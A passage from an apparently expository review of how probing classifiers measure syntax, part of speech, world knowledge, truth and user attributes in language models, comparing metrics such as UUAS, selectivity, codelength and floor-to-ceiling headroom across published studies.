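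Maudslay and colleagues trained the structural probe and the parser on the final layer of multilingual BERT, a 2018 model, in nine languages. The parser had the higher UUAS in seven of them, leading by 11.1 points in English. But the structural probe did better on distance correlation in all nine, which measures how well the predicted order of distances matches the true order.

Two possible results for "The dog chased cats" show how the metrics can conflict. The last two columns give squared distances between the transformed vectors.

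| Pair | Tree distance | Layout A | Layout B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The, dog | 1 | 10 | 1.2 |
| dog, chased | 1 | 4 | 1.0 |
| chased, cats | 1 | 10 | 1.0 |
| The, chased | 2 | 18 | 1.1 |
| dog, cats | 2 | 18 | 2.0 |
| The, cats | 3 | 16 | 2.1 |
| **UUAS** | | 100% | 67% |
| **Distance correlation** | | 0.76 | 0.78 |

Layout A gives the right tree, because its three shortest distances are the true edges, but it puts "The" and "cats", the two words farthest apart in the tree, closer together than pairs at tree distance 2. Layout B orders the distant pairs correctly but attaches "The" to "chased". Edges matter even less to the correlation in longer sentences, because a 20-word sentence has 190 word pairs and only 19 edges.

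The choice of metric therefore depends on the hypothesis. UUAS is enough to test whether the vectors reveal which words are connected. Testing Hewitt and Manning's stricter hypothesis, that the distances encode the whole tree, also requires the correlation. Maudslay and colleagues tentatively prefer UUAS, and argue that anyone who proposes a new metric has to justify it. When they recomputed the distances by counting edges in each predicted tree, the difference in correlation between the probe and the parser almost disappeared, averaging 0.0006 in the parser's favour. So the parser's correlation had been low because of how it arranged distant pairs of words, not because its trees were worse. But the recomputed values are not distances between vectors, so they don't test the stricter hypothesis.

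A reviewer objected that a parser trained to produce trees can't show whether the trees were already in the vectors. Maudslay and colleagues replied that the structural probe learns from the same trees, converted into distances. Their reply is convincing, but neither method's metric shows whether the probe found the tree from syntax or from other clues, such as word meanings.

### Jabberwocky sentences

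In ordinary text, the structure of a sentence can often be guessed from the meanings of its words. Someone who saw only the words "dog", "chased" and "cats" could guess that they belong together. *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (Maudslay and Cotterell, 2021) removes this cue by testing probes on sentences like those in Lewis Carroll's poem "Jabberwocky", where invented words appear in normal English grammar.

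They started from a list of one-syllable English pseudowords and added regular endings, which gave 1,361 word forms. They then replaced nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in the test sentences of an English treebank with pseudowords of the same grammatical form. They kept function words such as "the" and "of", and content words with no matching pseudoword. The trees stayed the same, so a probe that relied on syntax alone should have scored as well as before. The probes had been trained only on normal sentences.

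Maudslay and Cotterell tested the large versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, all from 2018 or 2019. The parser-style probe's UUAS fell by 15.4 points on average. On BERT, the probe still beat a baseline of context-free word vectors and word positions by 20.4 points.

They scored the structural probe by distance correlation and compared it with a baseline that ignored the words and used the most common edges for a sentence of each length. BERT's lead over that baseline fell by 53%, from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's fell by 77%. GPT-2 scored 0.580, slightly below the 0.584 of a chain that connects each word to the next.

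These baselines are strong partly because there are few possible undirected, unlabelled trees. Five words can form only 125, and some are much more common than others. With directions and 36 relation labels, there are over a billion possible trees.

The probes evidently used more than syntax on normal sentences, but the size of the drop is hard to interpret. Maudslay and Cotterell make no claim about how much syntax the models have learned, because the probes may be at fault. They suggest training probes on nonsense as well, but had too few pseudowords to do so. Besides removing meaning, pseudowords may also have left the vectors with less information about parts of speech, because they were rare or absent in the models' training data and an ending such as "-s" can mark either a plural noun or a verb.

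Arps, Kallmeyer and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks*, made nonsense sentences from real words to avoid unfamiliar ones. They replaced each content word with another that occurs elsewhere in the treebank with the same part of speech, the same relation to its head and the same kinds of dependents. Language-specific rules then corrected details such as the choice between "a" and "an". Annotators judged 73 to 87% of the sampled German, English and French sentences grammatical.

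The probe in this study predicted directed, labelled trees in five languages. The share of words with the correct head fell by 3.2 to 7.3 points for multilingual BERT and 5.4 to 12.6 points for mGPT, a multilingual model that processes text from left to right. In English, BERT's score dropped from 74.2 to 70.4. Arps and colleagues conclude that the probe learns syntax independently of meaning.

The smaller drop suggests that unfamiliar words caused part of the loss on Jabberwocky sentences, although the two studies used different probes and models. Arps and colleagues' replacements also preserve some information about individual words. For example, they replace a verb that takes an object only with another verb that can take one, which helps the probe find the object. Linguists usually count this information as part of syntax, so this test seems to address the question more directly than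 one with invented words.

### Which theory of syntax?

Even when a probe relies on syntax, its score depends on the theory behind the annotated trees. Universal Dependencies (UD), the standard for many treebanks, connects content words directly to each other, while Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies (SUD) often connects them through function words. In "dogs slept in rooms", both connect "dogs" to "slept" and "in" to "rooms", but UD connects "slept" to "rooms" and SUD connects "slept" to "in". A network whose distances matched the SUD tree would therefore recover two of the three UD connections, a score of 67%.

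Kulmizev, Ravishankar and colleagues (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?*, trained structural probes with UD and SUD trees on multilingual BERT and on ELMo models for 13 languages. They combined the distance and depth probes to predict each word's head. On average, BERT's vectors fitted UD better, by 3 points at layer 7 and 4 points with a weighted average of all layers. In Italian and Japanese, the difference was over 10 points at some layers. Basque was the clearest exception, with SUD fitting better at several layers.

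UD trees are flatter than SUD trees, with an average height of 4.2 edges compared with 5.9, and this seems to explain most of the pattern. UD's advantage was larger in languages whose trees gained more height under SUD, with a correlation of 0.82. Languages such as Basque, Finnish and Turkish express many relations with word endings instead of separate function words, so their UD and SUD trees have similar heights.

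The preference for UD could mean that BERT organises sentences around content words, or that structural probes are worse at recovering tall trees. To check whether SUD is harder to learn in general, Kulmizev and colleagues trained full parsers by adjusting BERT's own weights. The parsers found the correct head for 89.9% of words with UD and 89.6% with SUD, which is not a significant difference. SUD is therefore not harder for a powerful parser, but it may still be harder for a single linear map, so the experiment can't show whether the preference comes from BERT's vectors or from the probe.

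### Controlled sentences

Ordinary treebanks contain many easy edges, which can hide systematic errors. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, therefore generated 80,000 sentences that separate distance, depth and distracting nouns. Examples include:

- "The mouse quickly and silently moves", where adverbs separate the subject from its verb.
- "The mouse by the cat beside the fox moves", where other nouns also come between them.
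- "The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves", where clauses are nested inside each other.

They tested the structural probe and the polar probe, which also predicts directions and labels, on BERT-large and two models from 2023, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B. The probes had been trained on ordinary English text.

Three words of distance between subject and verb lowered accuracy by about 40 percentage points. Accuracy also fell as edges got deeper in the tree, and at depth 10 in ordinary text the probes did no better than the models' original vectors. But distance mattered more than depth. When clauses were nested inside each other, the probes did best on the innermost subject and verb, which are deepest in the tree but closest together in the sentence.

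The predictability of the words had little effect, so Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest that the probes may handle nonsensical sentences better than long-range edges. This is consistent with the Jabberwocky results, because even the unexpected words in ordinary text appear in the model's training data.

The most revealing errors occurred in short sentences such as "The keys to the cabinet are big". The probes tended to connect the verb to both "keys" and "cabinet", so they often omitted the edge between "to" and "cabinet". Probes of BERT-large, whose attention works in both directions, made this mistake less often. Errors were also more common when the distracting noun agreed with the verb in number, as in "The mouse by the cat moves". The probes therefore appear to combine nearness with information about grammatical number, since agreement would make no difference if they relied on nearness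 alone.

Diego-Simón and colleagues compare these errors to those of people, who sometimes make a verb agree with the wrong noun. But people have no trouble understanding a sentence with one such phrase, so the similarity is limited. The probes still recovered trees much better than the original vectors or a baseline that used only word positions.

The cause of the errors is uncertain. Adjacent words are heavily over-represented among the edges in the training data, which may bias the probe towards short connections. The models may also represent syntax in a non-linear form that the probe can't recover, or they may fail to parse some sentences.

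### Scores for separate relations

The UUAS of a whole treebank also combines grammatical relations that the probe recovers at very different rates. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) reports the share of edges recovered for each of 42 relations in BERT-base, GPT-2 and the later models DeBERTa-v3, ModernBERT and GPT-J-6B.

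Scores were highest for relations within fixed expressions such as "as well as" and for the auxiliary in a passive verb. They were low for adverbial clauses, as in "the cookies burned because I forgot them in the oven", where the edge connects "burned" and "forgot". Frequency doesn't explain the difference, since the validation data contained 293 edges for adverbial clauses and 286 for passive auxiliaries.

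Two factors explained most of the variation. One was the distance between the connected words in the sentence, and the other was the variety of words that can be the head. Vigneaux and colleagues measured variety with a version of entropy that takes account of similar meanings:

$$H^{\text{sim}}=-\sum_x p(x)\log_2\sum_y Z_{xy}\,p(y).$$

Here $p(x)$ is how often word $x$ is the head of the relation, and $Z_{xy}$ is the cosine similarity of two word vectors, with negative values set to 0. If a relation has two equally common heads whose vectors have a similarity of 0, $H^{\text{sim}}$ is 1 bit, the same as ordinary entropy. It falls to about 0.42 bits at a similarity of 0.5, and to 0 if the vectors are identical.

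For BERT-base, the best fit for the share of edges recovered was

$$1.045-0.252\,m-0.082\,H^{\text{sim}}+0.163\,s,$$

where $m$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the logarithm of word distance. Doubling all the distances in a relation lowers its predicted score by about 17 percentage points, and an extra bit of variety among its heads lowers it by about 8. The formula accounts for 74% of the variation between relations in BERT-base and 61 to 75% in the other models. The variety of dependents had no similarly significant effect.

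Such a pattern could come from the treebank or the scoring method, so Vigneaux and colleagues repeated the analysis on a version of RoBERTa that other researchers had trained on sentences with shuffled words. The best UUAS for this model was 9.3, compared with 81.5 for BERT-base. The coefficient for distance shrank from −0.252 to −0.002, and the coefficient for variety changed sign. The original pattern therefore depends on what a model learns from ordered text.

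This check doesn't show that the normal models learned syntax instead of simpler facts about word order. Hewitt and Manning found that a chain connecting neighbouring words gets nearly half of the edges right. In a random tree of $n$ words, any two words share an edge with probability $2/n$, or 10% for a sentence of 20 words. The shuffled model's score is close to that, so the probe apparently couldn't identify neighbouring words from its vectors. A model that encoded word order but not syntax would be a better comparison.

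Vigneaux and colleagues interpret the effect of varied heads as a limit on the model's abstraction. A model with a fully abstract notion of "object" would represent the relation equally well for every verb. That is plausible, but the effect could also come from the probe, because a single matrix that works for every head is harder to find when the heads are more varied.

### When the tree distance stays the same

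The experiments so far compare a probe's output with annotated trees and treat any difference as an error. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (May 2026) looks for cases where the probe's output differs from the tree but might be correct. In the 13 models it tested, the probe's distance between an embedded clause's subject and verb varied with the type of clause, although the two words were always one edge apart in the tree.

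The questions also had different main verbs, such as "see", "expect" and "think", whose meanings might have caused the changes. A further test therefore used "expect" in two types of clause:

- "What did she expect him to eat?"
- "What did she expect he ate?"

The subject and verb were again farther apart in the clause with "to eat", at most layers in every model, so the meaning of the main verb can't explain this difference. The finding that finite clauses have shorter distances than bare ones was less consistent. With "expect" as the main verb, the typical distance was slightly longer in finite clauses than in bare ones in four of the 13 models.

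The intervention mentioned earlier provides stronger evidence because it leaves the sentence unchanged. The researchers took a question such as "What did she expect him to eat?" and replaced the vector for "expect" with that of a verb like "think", which introduces a finite clause. Phase theory predicts that this will move "what" and "him" farther apart and "him" and "eat" closer together, and that the reverse replacement will do the opposite. The 8 models that matched the predictions showed all four changes. Swapping two verbs that introduce the same type of clause had smaller effects in no consistent direction.

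The shifts may still come from something simpler than phase theory. The vector for "think" probably encodes a prediction that a subject and its verb will follow side by side, and this could influence how the model represents the next words. In English, that prediction nearly always coincides with a particular type of clause. The paper suggests testing languages whose word order or case endings mark clauses differently.

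### Weighing the two readings

Surface regularities clearly affect structural probes, as the errors in "The keys to the cabinet are big" show, but they can't account for the whole score. Multilingual BERT lost only 3 to 7 points on nonsense made from real words, and it would have lost much more if probes relied mainly on familiar combinations of words. Probes would also hardly beat the chain, which links adjacent words, if they relied mainly on how close words are in the sentence.

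The annotated trees are also an imperfect standard, since a network could score lower if its distances match SUD instead of UD. That can explain only some of the errors, because both UD and SUD connect "to" with "cabinet", and neither makes "cabinet" the subject of the verb. The clause-type results show that probe distances reflect more than the number of edges, but the changes are small, and their link to a particular theory of syntax is uncertain.

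The most likely explanation, which combines the two readings, is that the vectors contain a good deal of syntax and the probe recovers it with a bias towards short and familiar connections. If so, a high UUAS is evidence that syntax is present, but differences of a few points are a poor way to rank models. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, found that syntactic probes' scores didn't predict how well 32 models distinguished grammatical from ungrammatical sentences overall.

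Diego-Simón and colleagues propose training probes on controlled sentences as well as testing on them, so that long edges are no longer rare in the training data. This could show how much of the bias comes from the probe. If a new probe handled unseen sentences of the "keys to the cabinet" type, the information must already have been in the vectors. If it still failed, the cause could be the model or the restriction to a linear map, and the next step would be to try a non-linear probe.

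## Do the definitions reach different verdicts on the same model?

ELMo, a language model from 2018, is a convenient test case because researchers have applied most of the measures to it. Different measures give different results for which of its two contextual layers better represents part of speech.

### Two layers of ELMo

| Measure | Probe | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Better layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
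| Accuracy (%) | linear | 97.2 | 96.6 | 1 |
| Accuracy (%) | one hidden layer | 97.3 | 97.0 | 1 |
| Selectivity (points) | linear | 26.0 | 31.4 | 2 |
| Selectivity (points) | one hidden layer | 4.5 | 8.8 | 2 |
| Usable information beyond the word vectors, separate probes (bits) | linear | 0.20 | 0.16 | 1 |
| The same, conditional probing (bits) | linear | 0.22 | 0.20 | 1 |
| Online code (kilobits, shorter is better) | two hidden layers | 96 | 115 | 1 |
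| Variational code (kilobits, shorter is better) | two hidden layers | 85 | 103 | 1 |
| Mutual information | none | equal | equal | neither, if no information is lost |

The rows come from three studies. Hewitt and Liang measured accuracy and selectivity on the Penn Treebank, and Voita and Titov calculated codelengths on the same treebank with a larger probe. Hewitt and colleagues measured usable information on another corpus, with 17 tags instead of 45. The two layers can be compared within each row, but the sizes of the gaps between them are not strictly comparable across studies.

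With the linear probe, layer 1's lead of 0.6 points in accuracy amounts to about 240 more correct answers on the 40,117 words in the development set. With Voita and Titov's larger probe, the ranking depended on the random starting weights. Layer 1 led by about 100 of 56,684 test words with one set of weights, and layer 2 led by about 60 with another.

Selectivity reverses the ranking because it subtracts accuracy on random word labels from accuracy on real tags. From layer 1 to layer 2, the linear probe loses 0.6 points on real tags but 6.0 points on random labels (71.2 to 65.2), so its selectivity rises by 5.4 points. Layer 2 has higher selectivity because words are harder to identify from it. The difference in how easily words can be identified explains only part of layer 1's lead in usable information, since conditional probing halves that lead but doesn't remove it.

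Codelength counts the bits needed to learn the tags as well as the errors that remain. The codelength for layer 2 is 19 kilobits longer, a small but stable difference of 0.02 bits for each of the 950,028 training words. Voita and Titov's variational method also kept a somewhat larger probe for layer 2, with hidden layers of 75 and 41 units instead of 55 and 35.

Selectivity and codelength disagree because selectivity favours a layer from which word identity is harder to recover, while codelength for the real tags does not. Measuring selectivity in bits instead of accuracy points has little effect on the disagreement. Random labels take 515 kilobits to encode at layer 1 and 717 at layer 2. Subtracting the code for the real tags leaves 419 and 602 kilobits, so a selectivity score in bits would also favour layer 2.

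Mutual information is the same for layers 1 and 2 if different inputs always get different vectors, as Pimentel and colleagues assume. Otherwise, a sentence's layer-2 vectors together cannot contain more information about its tags than the layer-1 vectors they are computed from. But a single layer-2 vector could contain more information about its word than that word's layer-1 vector, because it can also depend on the layer-1 vectors of other words.

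### Trained and untrained layers

The pattern is different when layer 2 is compared with untrained layers on top of the same word vectors. A linear probe scores 96.6 on layer 2 and 96.3 on the untrained layers, and a probe with a hidden layer scores 97.0 and 97.1. Accuracy alone therefore gives little sign that layer 2 has learned anything about parts of speech. Selectivity clearly favours layer 2, by 31.4 to 20.6 with the linear probe and 8.8 to 1.6 with the hidden layer. Codelength also favours layer 2, at 216 kilobits against 294 in Voita and Titov's experiment on a different corpus.

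Hewitt and Liang use this case to argue for selectivity. Pimentel and colleagues instead conclude that a probe that misses the difference is too weak and that the researcher should use a stronger one. But by their own theorem, a perfect probe would find no difference, so a stronger probe would not help someone who wants to know what training changed.

For other properties, the better layer can depend on the probe or the code. For dependency edges, selectivity is higher on layer 1 with a bilinear probe (6.7 against 6.2) but higher on layer 2 with a probe that has a hidden layer (1.4 against −1.0), although both probes are more accurate on layer 1. The two codes agree on part of speech but disagree on named entities, where the online code is shorter for layer 2 (26 kilobits against 27) and the variational code is shorter for layer 1 (27 against 30).

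Layer 1 is the better choice for a simple tagger built on one ELMo layer, because it gives a linear probe higher accuracy and is easier to learn from. Layer 2's higher selectivity suggests that its probe relies less on recognising words, but does not make layer 2 better for tagging.

### The same disagreement in newer models

Li and Subramani found a similar split when they followed two newer models, OLMo 2 7B and Pythia 6.9B, through training. The accuracy of probes for a word's dictionary form tended to fall, while their selectivity gradually rose. Falling accuracy suggests that the models were losing information about the dictionary form, but rising selectivity suggests that they were representing it better. The two trends can occur together if individual word forms become harder to recognise, because that lowers scores on both real and random labels.

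The choice of measure also matters when researchers look for the layer that best represents a property. *Where meaning lives* (2026), a study of psychological properties of words, uses selectivity as its main measure and also reports the raw scores. Its control shuffles the labels among words. Memorising does not help a probe predict the shuffled labels, so this control is less likely than Hewitt and Liang's to change the ranking of layers.

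### Floor, ceiling and headroom

Selectivity and codelength help compare probes or layers, but many claims about current models concern a single score, such as a high correlation between a probe's predictions and the locations of cities. *How High Is 0.6?* (October 2026) proposes comparing such a score with a floor, which is how well simple inputs already predict the target, and a ceiling, which is how well the full input could predict it.

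For numerical properties, the method uses $R^2$, the share of a property's variance that the predictions explain. Perfect predictions give 1, and always guessing the average gives 0. Let $T$ be the property, $O$ the simple inputs and $I$ the full input, which includes $O$. The floor and ceiling are

$$\rho_O^2=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(T\mid O)]}{\mathrm{Var}(T)},\qquad \rho_I^2=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(T\mid I)]}{\mathrm{Var}(T)}.$$

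$\mathrm{Var}(T\mid O)$ is the variance that remains once $O$ is known, so $\rho_O^2$ is the best $R^2$ that anyone could achieve from $O$. The headroom is $\rho_I^2-\rho_O^2$. If a probe of the representation $H$ scores $R_H^2$, the share of the headroom it recovers is

$$U_H=\frac{R_H^2-\rho_O^2}{\rho_I^2-\rho_O^2}.$$

Two results for scGPT, a model trained on gene activity in single cells, show the effect. The probe predicted a gene's effective precision, which depends on how much its activity really varies between cells and on how thoroughly the measurement covered each cell. On one dataset the probe scored 0.81. Coverage alone gave 0.60 and the estimated ceiling was 0.97, so the probe recovered 57% of the headroom between them. On another dataset the probe scored 0.57, coverage alone gave 0.13, and the ceiling was the same, so the probe recovered 52%. The model added a similar share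 of the headroom on both datasets, although the raw scores were far apart.

The method extends conditional probing, which measures what a representation adds to a baseline. If a probe predicts a number with a fixed spread around it, its log-loss is the squared error plus a constant, after suitable scaling. The usable information is then $\mathrm{Var}(T)\,R^2$, and the conditional gain, divided by the variance, is the rise in $R^2$ when the probe receives $H$ as well as $O$:

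$$\frac{I_{\mathcal V}(H\to T\mid O)}{\mathrm{Var}(T)}=R_{O,H}^2-R_O^2.$$

Dividing this gain by the headroom gives a conditional version of $U_H$. With ideal probes, this version is never lower than $U_H$, because conditioning restores any part of $O$ that the representation has discarded.

### A test with known limits

*How High Is 0.6?* tests the method on small transformers trained to do meta-analysis, which combines the results of several studies into one estimate. Each example gives the model the results $x_i$ and sampling variances $\sigma_i^2$ of 32 studies, but not the heterogeneity $\tau^2$, which is how much the true effects differ between studies. A good estimate weights each study by $1/(\sigma_i^2+\tau^2)$, so the model has to infer $\tau^2$ from how widely the results scatter.

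The probe predicts the logarithm of the total weight. The simple inputs are the sampling variances, and the full input adds the results. The researcher generated the data from known formulas, so numerical integration gives the floor and the ceiling exactly.

| Data | Floor | Ceiling | Probe | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like the training data | 0.01 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 78% |
| Noisier studies | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 82% |

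With noisier studies the probe's score falls by more than a third, but the ceiling falls too, because the results now contain less information about $\tau^2$. The probe still recovers about the same share of what is left, so its lower score doesn't by itself show that the representation has become worse. Headroom can also disappear because the floor rises towards the ceiling, which happens when the property hardly depends on the hidden variable. Here the floor rose by only 0.08, so most of the lost headroom came from the fall in the ceiling.

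Conditional probing alone would have been misleading. With linear probes, the conditional gain fell from 0.58 to 0.31, but the headroom also fell, from 0.62 to 0.33, so the gain's share of the headroom stayed at about 95%. This share is higher than the 78% and 82% in the table because the ceiling is lower when it is computed using only linear predictions from a fixed set of summaries.

Although the share held steady on the new data, the whole model's prediction error rose from 1.03 to 2.08 times that of an estimator that knows $\tau^2$. Some of that rise is unavoidable, since $\tau^2$ is harder to infer from noisy studies. The paper doesn't give the lowest possible error without knowing $\tau^2$, so it's unclear how much of the rise a better model could avoid.

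### Places and dates in Llama-2

*How High Is 0.6?* then applies the method to four well-known claims about language models. One is Gurnee and Tegmark's 2024 report that linear probes on the vectors of Llama-2, a 2023 model family, could predict the coordinates of places and the dates connected with people, works and headlines. To set the floor, the paper trains predictors on the spelling of each name, using counts of two- to four-character strings. It sets the ceiling to 1.

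| Names | Spelling floor | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-70B | Share, 7B | Share, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 70% | 77% |
| US places | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 63% | 75% |
| New York City places | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.36 | −17% | 4% |
| Historical figures | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 46% | 58% |
| Entertainment | 0.16 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 75% | 86% |
| News headlines | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 21% | 54% |

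Spelling predicts a surprising amount about location, presumably because place names reflect local languages. The probes still recover 63 to 77% of the headroom for world and US places, so they find much that spelling doesn't provide. For New York City, the floor's 95% confidence interval runs from 0.29 to 0.37. The larger model's score is inside that interval and the smaller model's is below it, so the probes show no sign of a city map beyond clues such as borough names and street numbers. Gurnee and Tegmark suggested that larger models may form spatial models of a city, but a larger model might instead make better use of these clues.

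The rows for dates show why a raw score is hard to interpret. Llama-2-7B scores 0.79 for both historical figures and entertainment, but that is 46% of the headroom for historical figures, whose names reveal a lot about their era, and 75% for entertainment. The low floor for entertainment may partly reflect the data split, which kept all of a creator's works on the same side, so a predictor could not apply spelling clues from one of a creator's titles to another.

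*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) used a different floor on the same lists of places and historical figures. It replaced the language model's vectors with static word vectors, which reflect the words that usually appear near each word, and averaged them over each name. The $R^2$ was 0.50 to 0.59 for places and 0.42 to 0.57 for the year of death. These floors are close to those from spelling, and the Llama-2 probes are again well above them.

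Barenholtz then tried a stronger baseline, with one static vector for each Wikipedia article. Each vector belongs to a particular town or person, whereas a language model has to infer which one an ambiguous name refers to. These vectors matched Pythia-2.8B for places and Llama-2-7B for years of death, so against this floor the two models' probes would recover little or none of the headroom. Because the baseline doesn't have to resolve names, it is a poor floor for testing whether the model processes them, but a good one for testing whether the model needs a map in addition to learned associations.

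He also separated finding the right country from placing a location correctly within it. A predictor that knows only the country can score well by guessing the country's average coordinates. The language models' advantage over static word vectors came mostly from finding the right country or century, and none of the representations ordered places or people well within those groups. A high $R^2$ for world places is therefore weak evidence of a detailed map, even when much of the headroom is recovered.

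### The Othello board

The second claim concerns the Othello model discussed under usable information, which received only sequences of moves. The moves determine the board completely, so the ceiling really is 1. *How High Is 0.6?* builds three floors, each using more information about the moves than the last, but none computes which discs those moves turned over. The table gives the share of headroom recovered above each floor.

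| Information in the floor | Floor for black/white/empty | Linear probe (0.74) | Nonlinear probe (0.89) | Linear probe for mine/theirs/empty (0.99) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move number and square | 0.62 | 33% | 72% | 96% |
| Also the last four moves | 0.66 | 24% | 68% | 96% |
| Also who placed each disc | 0.80 | −30% | 45% | 92% |

The strongest floor is given which squares are empty and who first placed a disc on each of the others. It is right on every empty square and on 64% of occupied squares, and its errors come where later moves have turned a disc over. A linear probe for black and white pieces is less accurate overall than this floor, so its accuracy of 0.74 is no evidence that the model tracks turned discs. Adding the model's vectors to the floor's information lowered a linear probe's accuracy by 0.001.

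When the labels instead mark each piece as mine or theirs, the strongest floor is 0.81, the linear probe reaches 0.99, and adding the model's vectors to the floor's information raises accuracy by 0.18. The model does encode the effect of turning discs over, in a form that a linear probe can read with relative labels but not with absolute ones. The nonlinear probe can read some of this effect with absolute labels too, and its score is probably an underestimate because the probes had only about 4,700 training positions per square, fewer than in the original study.

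The table also shows that a probe's share of the headroom depends heavily on the floor. A researcher whose floor used only the move number and the square would have credited the linear black-and-white probe with a third of the headroom.

### True and false statements

In 2023, Marks and Tegmark reported that a single direction in Llama-2's vectors separates true statements from false ones, and that probes trained on one collection of statements work on others. *How High Is 0.6?* computes a floor for these probes, which is the score that can be reached using only the words and short strings of characters in each statement. The floor is near chance within most collections, but it is 0.97 to 0.99 for statements that one number is larger or smaller than another. A probe trained and tested on those statements therefore shows little beyond what their wording reveals.

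Transfer to a different kind of statement is a better test, because clues in the wording seldom carry over:

| Training statements | Test statements | Text floor | Llama-2-13B | Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger than, smaller than | Spanish–English translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Cities, negated cities | Negated translations | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Negated cities | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
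| Larger than | Smaller than | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

In the first two rows, predictions from text alone are no better than chance, while the probes are almost always right. These are among the strongest results in the re-analysis. In the last two rows, a text predictor trained on "larger than" gets every "smaller than" statement wrong, because the same pair of numbers now has the opposite answer. The probe of the 13B model does almost as badly, so it evidently learned something tied to the order of the numbers rather than to truth. Both successful transfers used training statements with opposite wordings, which probably prevented the probe from relying on such a clue.

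Later studies also disagree about how well truth probes transfer. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes trained on simple statements generalise well to logical combinations of statements and to question answering, but that only more capable models have a consistent truth direction. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) reports limited transfer for several existing probes. Their performance also dropped when they received the vectors of every token in a statement instead of just the last. The choice of training statements and the way the probe reads the tokens could both account for such differences.

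### Attributes of the user

The fourth claim is that Llama-2-Chat builds a model of its user. Probes of its vectors identified the user's age group, gender, education and socioeconomic status with 94 to 98% accuracy.

| Attribute | Text floor | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Gender | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Education | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.96 | 0.97 |

A classifier that counts words and character strings does about as well as the probes, and every probe's score falls within the 95% interval for the classifier's score. This is because language models wrote the conversations while playing users with a given attribute, so the attribute was meant to show in the text. When the classifier was trained on conversations by GPT-3.5 and tested on ones by Llama-2-Chat, its accuracy dropped to between 0.76 and 0.90 for the three attributes with suitable data, so some of its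 success had come from the writing style of the model that produced the conversations.

We can't tell from these conversations whether Llama-2-Chat has a model of its users, because the attribute is so easy to guess from the wording that a probe has almost no room to do better. A better test would need conversations in which the attribute is hard to guess that way.

The same caution applies to recent claims about emotion and pain. Other researchers have predicted the emotions of story characters from the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and detected descriptions of pain from the activations of 25 open-weight models. Barenholtz found that static word vectors rank a sentence about pain above a matched control sentence 85 to 88% of the time. For twelve emotions, the figure was 84 to 88%, even though the story writers had been told not to name the emotion. The stories evidently still contained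 vocabulary associated with it. They were newly generated because the originals were not public.

### What the floor and ceiling leave uncertain

For the language-model studies, *How High Is 0.6?* sets the ceiling to 1 because a realistic one would require knowledge that the probe's training data do not contain. If the true ceiling is lower, the method understates the share of headroom recovered. With a ceiling of 0.95 for world places, Llama-2-7B would recover about 79% of the headroom instead of 70%. If the floor is underestimated, the method overstates the share, and a better text predictor could always raise the floor. The percentages are therefore approximate, and when the probe and floor scores are close, it is safer to compare them directly.

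The percentages are also unstable when the headroom is small. For education, the probe is only about one point below the floor, but its share of the headroom is −24%.

A text floor also differs from the floor in the formula. Counts of short character strings nearly identify a name, and a predictor without limits could look up the place and give its exact coordinates. It could then predict about as well from the spelling as from the full input, leaving almost no headroom. The paper instead estimates how well certain predictors can learn the property from the text, given the probe's own training examples. It therefore compares how usable the text and the model's vectors are, and the result depends on the predictors and the amount of data, as usable information and codelength do.

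The method also requires the researcher to decide which inputs count as simple. The results for Othello and Wikipedia vectors show that this decision can change the conclusion, so *How High Is 0.6?* recommends making it before looking at the probe's scores. If there is no obvious choice, the paper recommends reporting several floors of increasing strength.

### Choosing a measure

Most of these disagreements disappear once the research question is specific enough:

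| Research question | Measure | What to report with it |
|---|---|---|
| Could the probe have succeeded by memorising words? | Selectivity, for probes of the same vectors | The control task and the data split |
| How much does context reveal about the property, regardless of the network? | Gain in mutual information, estimated with the strongest available probes | The baseline and the remaining probe error |
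| How much of the property could a certain kind of reader use, such as a linear output layer? | Usable information | The family of probes and the reason for choosing it |
| What does a layer add to the word vectors or to another layer? | Conditional usable information | The baseline |
| How easily can a probe learn the property from the vectors? | Online codelength, or surplus description length if datasets differ in size | The probe, the number of examples and any tolerance |
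| Do the distances between word vectors follow the syntax tree? | Structural probe, with UUAS for edges and distance correlation for the whole tree | The annotation scheme and a word-order baseline |
| Does the model provide more than simple inputs give away? | Probe score compared with a floor | The simple inputs and the predictors that use them |
| Did a score fall because the representation or the data changed? | Share of headroom recovered | How the ceiling was estimated |
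| Does the probe detect the property or clues in one dataset? | Transfer to a different dataset, compared with a text floor for the same transfer | Both datasets and the direction of transfer |

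## Does a model use what a probe finds in it?

Selectivity, usable information, codelength and structural probes all describe what a researcher can extract from a network's vectors. Many researchers want a probe to explain how the network computes its output, so they need to know whether the network uses the property the probe finds. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) argues that an accurate probe is no evidence either way, because later layers may ignore information that a probe can read. The same limitation applies when the information is measured in bits.

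### Properties that the task does not require

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks on a task for which certain properties were useless, then probed for those properties. The task was natural language inference, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. From a large collection of sentence pairs, they kept only those in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense was the same in every example, so it could not help a network choose an answer. They made one similar dataset with only singular subjects and another with only singular objects, and compared each network with one trained on the same number of ordinary pairs.

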